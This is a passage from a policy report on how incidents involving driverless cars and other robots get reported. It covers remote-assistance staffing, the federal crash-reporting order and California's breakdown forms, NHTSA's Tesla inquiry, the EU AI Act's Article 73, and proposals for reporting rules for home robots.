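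Operators could meet that limit with reserve staff, software that needs help less often or a smaller fleet. At the higher rate, 22 staff can support only 200 moving vehicles to the original standard, so the company would have to park the other 800 out of traffic. Zoox told Markey that it already monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. Fleet reductions should start automatically when waiting times rise, because 42% of the model's fleet is stationary after ten minutes, before most off-duty staff could log in.

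The hotline for emergency services needs its own staff. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to first responders, so dispatchers waited longer to reach the company when they most needed it. Waymo's assistants also serve the whole fleet from one pool, so a surge in San Francisco could in principle leave a car in Phoenix waiting.

Backup systems must not depend on whatever has just failed. A blackout can shut down mobile phone masts once their batteries run out, and the one in December also affected Waymo's own facilities. Spreading remote staff widely helps, because those in Arizona or the Philippines still have power when San Francisco loses it. Markey's report does not weigh this advantage against its concerns about overseas work. But no remote centre can help a car that has lost its connection. Aurora says that if nobody answers, its lorries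 make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Smith says that a car which merely pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not be classified as needing no human fallback. A rule could require cars to leave a junction on their own after a set wait, except when they may have hit someone.

Giving urgent cases priority delays the others very little. In the model, the 22 staff together finish a request every 2.7 seconds on average. A car blocking an ambulance would wait about three seconds for help at the front of the queue, instead of 18 minutes at the back, and the other cars would wait a few seconds longer. But the company has to know which car is urgent, and that information often comes from a dispatcher on the hotline.

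Finally, operators should have to run emergency drills. Koopman has called on Waymo to hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)). In the same article, the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre disputed that the blackout was a freak event, saying "California loses power all the time." A regulator could send simulated requests to a remote centre without warning, disable one of its networks, and have a real dispatcher ring the hotline at the busiest moment. The drill should continue until the last simulated car has been cleared from the road, because a test that ended when someone answered the phone would miss most of what went wrong in December.

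## Crash and breakdown reports for driverless vehicles

American companies report driverless-car crashes to the federal government, and in California they now also report breakdowns. Until 2026, the state DMV learned of stalled cars only from social media and the news, according to the California Assembly paper.

### Which crashes companies must report

The federal duty comes from the Standing General Order (SGO), which NHTSA first issued in June 2021. It covers automated driving systems and also *Level 2* driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road throughout. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company owes a report only if all of these conditions hold:

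1. NHTSA has named the company and served it with the order. Private owners and unlisted companies owe nothing.
2. A crash happened on a public road in the United States. A crash is a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. It also counts if the company's car contributed to an impact between others, for example by braking suddenly.
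3. The system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. An attempt to switch the system on counts, even if the system refused.
4. The crash was serious enough to fall into one of the categories in the table below.
5. The company has received notice of the crash.

Federal crash-reporting rules don't cover near misses or stoppages, so a robotaxi could block a fire station for an hour without its operator having to file a federal report.

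The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out a crash because the driving system switched off just before impact. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign. NHTSA found that this happened within 2.5 seconds of the driving system shutting down over a rounding error. A rule that covered only systems still running at impact would have excluded the crash. The window works less well for stalled cars. If a robotaxi loses power and a lorry hits it ten minutes later, its driving system was arguably not engaged in the last 30 seconds, and the company could treat the crash as outside the order.

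The deadline depends on the severity of the crash.

| Crash | Deadline until 15 June 2025 | Deadline since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 1 day after notice, with an update within 10 days | 5 days after notice |
| An air bag deploys or a vehicle needs a tow, with none of the above | 5 days after notice | 5 days after notice; towing counts only for automated driving systems |
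| Lesser damage, automated driving systems only | The following month, for every crash | The 15th of the following month, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

The $1,000 threshold mainly excludes reports of minor impacts to stationary robotaxis. NHTSA considers such reports less useful for finding defects, although it accepts that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary. If a van causes $800 of damage to a robotaxi that has stalled in a traffic lane, nobody has to report the crash, even if the stall caused it.

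The report form has fields for the vehicle, the road, what the car hit, the damage and injuries, how the company learned of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. The company describes the events before, during and after the crash in a free-text narrative. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, lists no field for detection time, staff response or clearance time. These appear only if the company includes them in the narrative, which it may ask NHTSA to keep confidential.

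If the company learns something new about the injuries, the damage or certain other fields in its report, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. It has no duty to seek that information, so a company that hears of a "minor bump" does not have to find out whether anyone later went to hospital.

Crash reports have led to investigations. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), they prompted the agency in October 2024 to examine crashes in poor visibility involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. To find such patterns, investigators need the reports soon enough to connect one crash with the next.

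### From one day to five

NHTSA had relaxed its reporting deadlines before 2025. In 2015 it ordered 25 carmakers to report air-bag inflator ruptures within one day, and three weeks later it extended the limit to five days, according to Jones Day's *Hands Off No More Incident Reporting of Highly Automated Vehicles to DOT* (2021). In 2023 it gave companies five days to report the less serious crashes covered by its Standing General Order (SGO), according to Walters and Watkins's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023). The 2025 amendment extended the five-day limit to deaths and hospital cases.

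NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains the change. Companies had complained that the one-day limit forced them to keep staff available every weekend and holiday. NHTSA often did not follow up for several days, and most companies contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash, without waiting to file the formal report.

The staffing complaint is reasonable for a small developer, but less so for a robotaxi company that already staffs a control room all night. NHTSA's slowness is a weak reason because it could equally justify hiring more investigators. Relying on informal contact can leave regulators without important facts, as when Cruise met NHTSA the morning after its crash but did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

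In public comments that NHTSA summarised in 2026, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, asked for this deadline to be five business days instead of five calendar days. NHTSA refused and suggested that companies file early to avoid weekends. Other commenters asked for independent checks on the reports, which the agency also rejected, partly because checks would delay information that it wants "while the evidence is still fresh". That argument is hard to reconcile with its decision to give companies four more days to report deaths.

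Separating the alert from the report would address most of these concerns. A company could have a few hours to tell NHTSA that someone was hurt, where the car is and who holds its data, and five days to explain what happened. The duty officer could send the alert without help from a lawyer or an engineer.

### The order after the 2026 renewal notice

NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order in its current form, according to its notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The notice contains no new crash categories or deadlines. The duty to report runs for three years from the third amendment, issued on 24 April 2025, so it should last until April 2028. The agency also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

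Federal agencies need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect information in this way, and nobody has to respond to a request that lacks a valid approval number. The office last approved the SGO on 6 March 2023, for three years. NHTSA was seeking a "reinstatement" in May 2026, so the approval may have lapsed that spring. A lapse could give a company an argument against a penalty for a report it owed then. Companies have kept filing, and Waymo, for example, reported the Atlanta crash of September 2026.

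The order named 106 companies in May. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours and that the companies will spend a total of 19,208 hours a year on reports, down from 31,319 under the earlier rules. That averages about 180 hours per company, or roughly a month's work for one person. Large fleets will spend far more than average, but the total is small for an industry of this size.

Several commenters wanted the order to cover more. NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the burden. It also declined to add fleet mileage because it uses the reports to spot defects early, not to compare companies.

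### A deadline that starts with notice

The five days run from when the company receives notice of the crash, however long ago the crash was. NHTSA defines notice to include information from any source and in any form, such as vehicle data, news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. The company cannot delay its report until it has verified the facts.

Because the order requires a report within five days of notice, a company can appear safer by not finding out about its crashes. Suppose two companies each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. The first company's cars send crash data at once, and it files 100 reports within five days of the crashes. The second company has a poor data link. It learns of 40 crashes immediately and another 20 three months later from lawyers' letters, and it never hears of the other 40. It files 60 reports, each within five days of notice. Both companies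 have obeyed the order, but the second appears to have had 40% fewer crashes.

NHTSA warns users of its crash data that a manufacturer with advanced data recording may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. The problem is greatest for driver-assistance systems in private cars, where the manufacturer may depend on the owner to report a crash. Robotaxi operators usually know of a crash within moments because their cars have many sensors and a permanent data link. But gaps in what companies know will matter more for driverless vehicles as manufacturers sell them to private owners, and they already exist for injuries that no sensor measures.

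A second deadline could run from the crash. For example, a company could have to report within five days of notice, and no later than 30 days after any crash that the vehicle's systems recorded. A broken data link would then expose the company to a penalty instead of protecting it. The limit would need an exception for facts that nobody could have known, such as an injury that a passenger first mentions two months later.

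Another remedy is to let someone outside the company trigger the reporting deadline. When a California police officer issues a notice of noncompliance to a driverless car, the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review. If the officer issues the notice without stopping the car, the officer also sends a copy directly to the DMV within 72 hours of the incident, so the DMV learns of the event even if the company's own systems missed it.

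### The inquiry into Tesla's late reports

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's crash reporting on 19 August 2025 (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). The agency had found numerous crashes that happened several months or more before Tesla reported them. Tesla was required to report most of them within one or five days of receiving notice. It submitted many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had since fixed (NHTSA, 2025, opening summary). The inquiry covers crashes involving driver-assistance systems as well as self-driving vehicles (Shepardson, *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*, 2025).

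On 10 October NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which listed by number more than 100 reports that the agency suspected were late. The agency asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash. It also asked for a list of every system outage since August 2021 that might have affected reporting. For some of the reports, Tesla had given its source as an "Internal Data Process Review", a data privacy request, or the National Transportation Safety Board. The last of these appears to mean that a federal crash investigator told Tesla about the crash.

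Two of the questions concern faults with different legal consequences. Some vehicles may have had defective communication modules, so their crash data never reached Tesla. In those cases Tesla could say it had no notice and that its reports were on time. In other cases, NHTSA understood that data sources had not been flagging reportable crashes as intended. If the data were already on Tesla's servers, the company had arguably received information "in any form", and the deadline had passed before anyone looked at the data. For reports credited to the internal review, NHTSA asked separately when the first employee was told, which suggests that it does not regard an employee's knowledge as the only possible starting point for the deadline.

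The agency also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which a newspaper had covered in September 2025. It asked how the company handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data do not support. Under the order, an allegation alone counts as notice.

Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding or a penalty since. Until it does, companies will not know whether the time limit for reporting a crash begins when the crash record is on a server but no one has read it.

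### California's breakdown reports

California used to require an annual report on *disengagements*, the occasions when a test car's automation failed or its driver had to take over for safety. The requirement applied only to test vehicles, so a company could run a commercial robotaxi service without filing one. New DMV regulations, finalised on 28 April 2026, replaced the annual report with more specific reports. The details are in the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, where *deployment* means commercial service or sale to the public.

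| Report | Testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Copy of the federal report, by the federal deadline | The same |
| Immobilizations | Monthly, for cars without a driver | Quarterly, for cars that need no human driver |
| System failures | Monthly, when a test driver had to take over | Quarterly, when the user of a car that still needs a human on standby had to take over |
| Hard braking | Monthly | None |
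| Miles driven | Monthly | Quarterly |

California requires companies to submit the full content of their federal collision reports. This matters because federal law bars NHTSA from sharing the parts a company has claimed as confidential, even with a state government. The DMV can also demand video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before the impact. If NHTSA rescinds its reporting order, companies must keep reporting to the state under the June 2025 version.

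System-failure reports cover less than disengagement reports because they include only malfunctions that prevent the software from driving reliably. But a company must report these failures even if a simulation predicted that no crash would have followed, and it must describe the cause of each in language that a non-technical reader can understand.

A driverless car can malfunction without appearing in either the system-failure reports or the immobilization reports. If its software fails and it pulls over to the kerb, the system-failure reports omit it because no human driver has taken over, and the immobilization reports omit it because it is not in an active traffic lane. A stop in a lane also goes unreported if the car eventually drives off by itself.

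The immobilization report comes closest to measuring an operator's response.

| Field | Use | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes stopped before a human drove the car, on the spot or remotely | Shows most of the clearance time | Has no clear end point if a truck tows the car away |
| Methods tried before a human stepped in: the car's own software, remote assistance or other | Shows whether remote help failed | Gives no times for the attempts |
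| How the car left the lane: for example, driven by company staff or a first responder, or towed | Shows who had to do the work | Leaves out when staff set off and arrived |
| Whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a police or fire station | Identifies the most harmful stops | Does not record how long responders waited |
| Whether it interfered with an active emergency scene | Separates these from ordinary traffic jams | Does not describe the interference |
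| Whether several of the company's cars were stuck within 50 metres of each other | Reveals clusters | Misses cars stuck all over a city, and jams between two companies' cars |

The company must also state the speed limit and whether the car stopped on rail tracks. The list of removal methods includes a command from a remote assistant, but a company could reasonably leave a car that moved after such a command out of its report, because no human had to retrieve or drive it.

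In California, the duty to report for deployed cars begins "after receipt of notice", so the state's rule has the same weakness as the federal one. Makers of privately owned cars do not have to give the date, time, location or vehicle number of an immobilization. Without these details, the DMV cannot match a report with a fire department's log.

Quarterly reports are due on the last day of March, June, September and December. The rule is unclear about whether a report due on 30 September covers the quarter ending that day or the previous one. The DMV may therefore learn of a stoppage three months after it happens under the first reading, or six months after under the second. A fire chief who wants to know why a robotaxi blocked the station would have to ask the company or the DMV directly.

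The data are too new to show much. If the rules took effect on the day the DMV finalised them, the duty to report test-car breakdowns monthly began on 26 August 2026. By early December, each testing company would have filed about three monthly reports, and there would be at most one quarterly report for each deployed fleet. The reporting clauses do not themselves require the DMV to publish these reports. NHTSA posts its crash data every month but gives only the month and year of each crash, so outsiders cannot check whether a company met the five-day deadline.

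### The European Union's timetable

The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles gives a manufacturer one month to report certain occurrences that it needs to remedy, and also requires a yearly report on how the system has performed in service. Besides crashes, these occurrences include driving outside the permitted conditions and failing to reach a minimal risk condition when necessary. A month is far too long to wait for an alert about an injury, but it gives the manufacturer time to find the cause. A regulator could combine this deadline with the American one, so that the company describes the crash within five days and explains the fault and its remedy within a month.

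### One stoppage on two forms

The company would have filed no federal report on the hypothetical robotaxi that blocked a fire station for 14 minutes, because the car hit nothing. Now suppose that this happened on 8 September 2026, and that at 14:06 a passing van scraped the stationary car while its driving system was still on, causing $1,500 of damage but no injury. The company would then have to complete both forms.

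| Item | California immobilization report | Federal crash report |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the report | Stopped in an active lane until a human drove it away | Damage above $1,000 |
| Due | 15 October for a test car; 30 September or 31 December for a commercial robotaxi | 15 October |
| Speed limit | 11.2 metres per second (25 mph) | Part of the description of the road |
| Time stopped | 14 minutes | Narrative only |
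| Methods tried | Driving system; remote assistance | Narrative only |
| Removal | Driven by company staff sent to the scene | Narrative only |
| Blocked responders | Yes, a fire station | Narrative only |
| Several cars stuck | No | Narrative only |
| System engaged | No field | Yes |
| Damage and injury | No field | Damage to the car; no injury |
| Car's request for help, 14:01 | No field | Narrative only |
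| Firefighter's call answered, 14:02:20 | No field | Narrative only |
| Remote assistant engaged, 14:03 | No field | Narrative only |

If the van had done only $800 of damage, the federal column would be empty. The last three rows give the times a regulator would need to decide whether the company was slow to notice, answer or send someone. The company logs all three times, and California could collect them by adding three boxes to its form.

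## Reporting rules for other robots, drones and medical devices

The federal crash order and California's breakdown forms cover vehicles on roads. For other machines, no general American rule requires anyone to report an accident simply because a robot caused it. The duty to report depends on whom the machine injured and what kind of product it legally is. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles injuries to warehouse workers, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handles dangerous home robots, the FAA handles drones, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles surgical robots. The European Union has a reporting rule for AI itself, Article 73 of its AI Act, but nobody has to report under it yet, and it will not apply directly to most robots.

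| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA, injuries at work | An employee dies, enters hospital as an in-patient, or loses a limb, other body part or eye | Employer | 8 hours after a death; 24 hours after the others | OSHA |
| CPSC, product hazards | Information that a consumer product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | Maker, importer, distributor or retailer | 24 hours after obtaining the information | CPSC |
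| FAA, small drones | Serious injury, any loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone | The pilot in command | 10 calendar days | FAA |
| FDA, makers of medical devices | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if repeated | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days; 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | FDA |
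| FDA, users of medical devices | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | 10 working days | FDA and the maker for a death; normally the maker alone for an injury |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | A consumer product causes a death or serious harm to health | Manufacturer | "Without undue delay" after learning of it | National authority |
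| EU AI Act, Article 73 (no practical effect before December 2027) | A high-risk AI system leads to death, serious harm or certain other serious damage | Provider, usually the developer | 15 days after awareness; 10 for a death; 2 in certain other cases | National market surveillance authority |

Some accidents are not covered by any of the American rules in the table. For example, a delivery robot might break a pedestrian's leg on a pavement. The pedestrian is not the company's employee, and the robot is not a consumer product, an aircraft or a medical device, so the company may not have to report the accident to anybody unless a city permit requires it.

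### What starts each duty

OSHA's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* covers only employees, so a shop need not report a customer whom its cleaning robot knocks down. OSHA's *A summary of the Fatality and Severe Injury and Illness Reporting Requirements* requires employers to report a death if it happens within 30 days of the incident, but a hospital stay only if it begins within 24 hours. If a robot arm hits a worker and she first enters hospital two days later, the employer must record the injury in its own log but need not report it urgently. OSHA's *Report a Fatality or Severe Injury* requires callers to give a brief description of the incident but has no separate entry for the machine involved, so anyone counting robot injuries has to search the descriptions.

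The CPSC duty to report begins when a company has information about a hazard, whether or not an accident has happened. It applies to makers, importers and retailers, but a company need not report if it knows that another has already adequately informed the commission. A company that is unsure may investigate first. The rule, reproduced by LegalFix, normally allows ten days, after which the commission treats the company as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have found. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) similarly treats a company as knowing what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. The federal crash order, by contrast, can make a carmaker with a poor data link look safer than its rivals. The due-care standard removes some of that advantage, because a maker cannot claim ignorance of complaints it failed to read. But it does not require makers to fit their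 robots with sensors that would detect an injury.

For drones, the FAA's Part 107 makes the pilot in command responsible for reporting accidents. This suits a photographer with one aircraft better than a company whose staff each supervise several. Large delivery services generally fly under other FAA approvals, which have their own conditions. A drone operator must also notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately if an accident causes death or serious injury. Aviation rules therefore separate the immediate alert from the written report, and the same separation would suit driverless cars.

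Part 803 of the FDA's regulations is the only American rule in the table that requires reports of particular malfunctions that hurt nobody. It is also clearer than the crash order about whose knowledge counts. A manufacturer becomes aware of an ordinary reportable event when any of its employees does, so the 30-day reporting period starts even if only a repair technician has heard of an injury. The rule still leaves open the question in NHTSA's Tesla inquiry of whether a company is aware of data that reached a server but that no employee had read.

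### When Article 73 applies

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It covers only high-risk AI systems, however, and no system belongs to that category until the part of the Act that defines it takes effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed that part. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides about the proposal, explains that duties elsewhere in the Act may apply in the meantime but "do not yet have practical effect". The start date now depends on the kind of system:

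- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, which could include a patrol robot that recognises faces
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that remain in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and lifts
- no direct application to products in Section B, which include cars, drones and, since July 2026, machinery.

Most robots, including home humanoids, are machinery, so the Commission must write new requirements for them into the EU's separate Machinery Regulation. These must reflect Article 73 and apply by 2 August 2028, but the amendment does not set how many days robot makers will have to report an injury.

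The move had a sound reason, since Perlo and colleagues had criticised the overlap between the AI Act and the machinery rules as confusing. EUROGIP (2026), a French occupational risk body, notes that in principle a manufacturer will no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. But the move also means that robot makers may have no AI-specific reporting duty until August 2028, about two years after the amendment.

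Medical devices stay in Section A, but Article 73 limits their reports to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, because the EU's device rules already cover injuries. A high-risk system already on the market when the new rules begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but this exemption does not apply to systems intended for public authorities.

Two other European rules apply in the meantime. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires manufacturers to report serious accidents with consumer products but sets no fixed deadline. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Connected Devices And Software*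 (2026). Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the duty extends to products already sold and to remote services that the maker designed for them. It should therefore cover the link through which a company's staff guide a robot. Under these rules, a maker has 24 hours to send a warning if an attacker makes its humanoid fall on someone, but no fixed deadline if an ordinary software error causes the fall.

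### How severity tiers work

A severity tier gives the most serious events the shortest deadline. The hard part is deciding what counts as "serious", and Article 73 and the FDA define it differently.

| Rule | Deadline | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious incident that is also a widespread breach of EU law protecting individuals |
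| Article 73 | 10 days | A death |
| Article 73 | 15 days | Any other serious incident |
| FDA, manufacturers | 5 working days | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or one for which the FDA has requested fast reports |
| FDA, manufacturers | 30 calendar days | Any other reportable death, serious injury or malfunction |

It makes sense that a wrecked power substation has a shorter deadline than a death, because the failure may go on harming people until somebody acts. The FDA applies this reasoning more consistently. It allows 30 days to report a death that seems isolated, but only five working days to report a fault that threatens many patients, even if it has killed nobody. OSHA's tiers, by contrast, depend only on how badly the worker was hurt.

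A simple calculation supports the FDA's approach for robots that share software. Suppose 20,000 robots have a fault that causes one serious injury per 100,000 robot-days.

Injuries per day = 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.2

If nobody acts before the report is due, the fleet will cause about six more injuries under a 30-day deadline, 1.4 under a one-week deadline and 0.2 under a one-day deadline. If only 20 such robots were in use, they would cause 0.006 more injuries in 30 days. The deadline should therefore depend as much on the number of machines that share a fault as on the first victim's injuries.

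The FDA's test depends on the manufacturer's own judgement, which is its weakness. A company can take 30 days to report if it doubts that its device needs a remedy, and it has commercial reasons to take that view. An outsider can verify a death or a hospital admission much more easily. A rule for robots could base the deadline for the first alert on injury, and the deadline for the explanation and remedy on the risk to other people.

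The reporting deadlines in Article 73 are upper limits. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the provider to report immediately after establishing a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, and for a death a suspicion is enough. The provider may send an incomplete report first. The regulator must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification, and it is rare for a regulator to have such a deadline.

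Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), serious harm to health can include temporary impairment of a body structure or a condition that requires hospitalisation. A broken wrist would probably qualify even if the patient was not hospitalised, whereas an American employer would not have to report that injury urgently. The guidance was due in August 2025. The Commission opened a consultation on the draft that September and had not published a final version by mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

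Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and so might obscure the cause. The European Commission's draft guidance gives software updates and modified log files as examples of such changes. The provider does not have to wait for permission, so it can still repair a dangerous fleet quickly by sending a short notice, copying the logs and then installing the fix.

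### Surgical robots and missing reports

Surgical robots provide the longest record of how robot incident reporting works in practice. In the dominant design, the da Vinci system, a surgeon at a console moves instruments inside the patient, so the robot does not make the decisions. Autonomous machines will nevertheless have the same reporting problems.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed the 10,624 reports about surgical robots in the FDA's public database from 2000 to 2013. Of these, 144 concerned deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into patients in 14.7% of the reports, and instruments moved unintentionally in 8.6%. Without the duty to report malfunctions, about three-quarters of these reports would be missing, including most of the early signs of trouble.

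Reported deaths and injuries averaged 83.4 per 100,000 procedures, or about one in 1,200, and the rate stayed fairly steady. The true rate of harm could be considerably higher, since this figure counts only reported cases. *Underreporting of Robotic Surgery Complications* (Cooper et al., 2013) compared the same database with court records and news coverage for 2000 to 2012. The database held 245 deaths and injuries linked to the da Vinci, and the researchers also identified eight cases that companies had failed to report properly. Their method could find only complications that led to a lawsuit or a news story, and most lead to neither, so the study shows that reports were missing but not how many.

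Everhart and colleagues (2025) measured late reporting by manufacturers across all medical devices in a BMJ study of about 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between 2019 and 2022. Some 71% arrived within 30 days of when the manufacturer said it had learned of the event. Another 4.5% took between 30 days and six months, 9.1% took longer, and 15.5% lacked usable dates. At least 13.6% therefore took more than 30 days, although the reporting rule is decades old.

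A regulator can find late reports automatically by comparing dates, but finding missing reports requires a source outside the company, such as hospital records or lawsuits. For a robot in a private home, such a source may not exist.

### A humanoid falls on a visitor

Suppose a humanoid robot is tidying an American living room while one of the maker's employees supervises it remotely. It topples onto the owner's friend, who breaks her wrist and spends the night in hospital. The table shows who must report in this case and in several variations.

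| Facts | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| As described | The maker, to the CPSC, if its information points to a reportable defect or risk | 24 hours after it has that information |
| The victim is a cleaner employed by a cleaning company | The maker, as above; and the cleaning company, to OSHA | 24 hours after the admission, for OSHA |
| The robot is legally a medical device for lifting patients | The maker, to the FDA instead of the CPSC | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days |
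| The home is in the European Union | The maker, to the national authority | Without undue delay |
| The home is in the EU and an attacker caused the fall | The maker, as above; and a cybersecurity warning | 24 hours, for the warning |
| The robot has no live connection and nobody tells the maker | Nobody | None |

In the original case, neither the owner nor the visitor has to report anything. The FAA and the FDA have no role, and the federal crash order does not apply because the accident did not happen on a public road. This would not change if the owner employed a cleaner directly, since OSHA's rules do not cover people who hire domestic help for their own homes.

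The maker knows about the fall immediately, but that knowledge does not by itself require a report. If the maker decides that the robot slipped on a loose rug and that the design is sound, it may conclude that it has no reportable information. If it takes the full ten days to investigate and then reports within 24 hours, the CPSC learns of the accident on the eleventh day. The CPSC encourages companies to report while they are still investigating, but a cautious legal department may prefer to wait. Requiring a report whenever someone is injured would remove this discretion, as the crash order does for cars.

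If the owner bought the robot outright and keeps it offline, the maker will not know that it fell unless somebody reports the accident. Due care obliges the maker to look into a complaint, but the owner has no duty to make one. In Europe the owner would have no such duty even if Article 73 applied, because the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out. The doctor who treats the wrist may record only a fall at home. The CPSC estimates product injuries from a sample of American emergency departments, which could eventually reveal a pattern among popular robots but would miss most individual accidents.

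Whether a maker learns about an accident depends more on its connection to the robot than on who owns it. A maker that still supervises a robot it has sold learns about accidents, but it may not if it rents out a robot that stays offline. Lawmakers could require every home robot to store a record of its falls, warn the owner after a hard fall, and carry a label with the maker's reporting number. If the robot later connected for an update, it could send the stored record. A visitor could also use the label to report an accident that the owner would rather not discuss.

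### Proposals for embodied AI in general

The gaps between these rules have led some researchers to propose measures for embodied AI as a whole. Perlo and colleagues recommend compulsory certification before sale, industry standards to provide clarity until legislation catches up, and clearer liability when a machine causes harm. They argue that existing tests were designed for robots whose behaviour stays fixed, and so are less suited to highly autonomous robots that keep learning. A further difficulty is that a robot trained in simulation may behave differently in a real kitchen.

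Certification would help with incident reports, because a certifier could refuse to certify a robot that kept no record of its falls. But a certificate describes the software that the certifier tested, and if the robot then learns or receives updates, only later evidence, such as incident reports, can show whether the result still holds. Clearer liability would give injured people a reason to come forward, though it might also make companies more guarded about what they write down.

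*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) is mainly about jobs. It argues that the greatest danger is the gap between how fast companies deploy robots and how fast governments notice and respond. It ranks this lag first because the lag comes before the other harms and determines whether anyone can limit them in time. Liu concedes that general-purpose robots are mostly still in research, pilots or early commercial use, and that large-scale effects are possible but not established. Even if lag is not the biggest risk, a reporting system is easier to build before millions of robots are in use.

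Two of Liu's proposals concern incidents. *Deployment visibility* would require large users and suppliers of robots to report regularly on which system and model version is running, where, for how many hours and on what tasks. The version is the most useful item for safety because, if three robots in different cities fall on people, a regulator needs to know whether they run the same software and how many other robots do.

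*Trigger-based adjustment* means that a government sets a threshold in advance and acts when the data cross it. In Liu's warehouse example, a review might begin when robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. Liu calls the figures illustrative, and no one has validated them. Triggers could also be set for injuries. A second serious fall involving one software version might trigger an automatic review, and a third might require the maker to restrict the robots until it found the cause. The threshold should account for fleet size, since three falls among 100 robots is a far higher rate than three among a million. With a trigger in place, officials would not have to decide under pressure whether a pattern was serious enough to investigate.

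Liu also suggests measuring the government's own response time from a verified signal to a substantive step, such as a formal review or a new enforceable obligation. A public statement or preliminary consultation does not count. By that standard, the Commission's draft guidance has not ended the lag over Article 73. Liu adds that speed means little if the reports cover only a small share of robots, and offline home robots are an obvious example of those that reports could miss.

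### Cost, household privacy and small makers

Companies can fairly object that every new report takes staff time, but injury reports should take little. A maker with 20 reportable falls a year would spend 40 hours on reports if each took two hours, NHTSA's estimate for car crashes. Finding the cause takes much longer, but a responsible maker would have to do that anyway. Malfunctions and routine deployment data are a more serious burden because there are many more of them. To reduce it, the FDA lets manufacturers of many devices report certain malfunctions in quarterly summaries. A robot rule could do the same and keep individual reports for injuries and for faults that might cause them.

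Privacy is a harder objection, because a robot that moves around a home can see and hear far more than a fixed security camera. Perlo and colleagues warn that companies or governments could misuse the data. A legal duty to detect every fall might push makers to keep a permanent video link to people's living rooms. After a fall, the robot could instead send the time, the software version, the readings from its joints and whether it had probably touched a person, without pictures or sound. Images could stay encrypted on the robot unless the owner released them or an investigator obtained legal authority. Even a bare fall report reveals something about a household, though, and an owner who wants a robot with no connection at all has a reasonable claim to one. Visitors have interests too, because they did not choose the robot and may be unable to show what it did to them without a recording.

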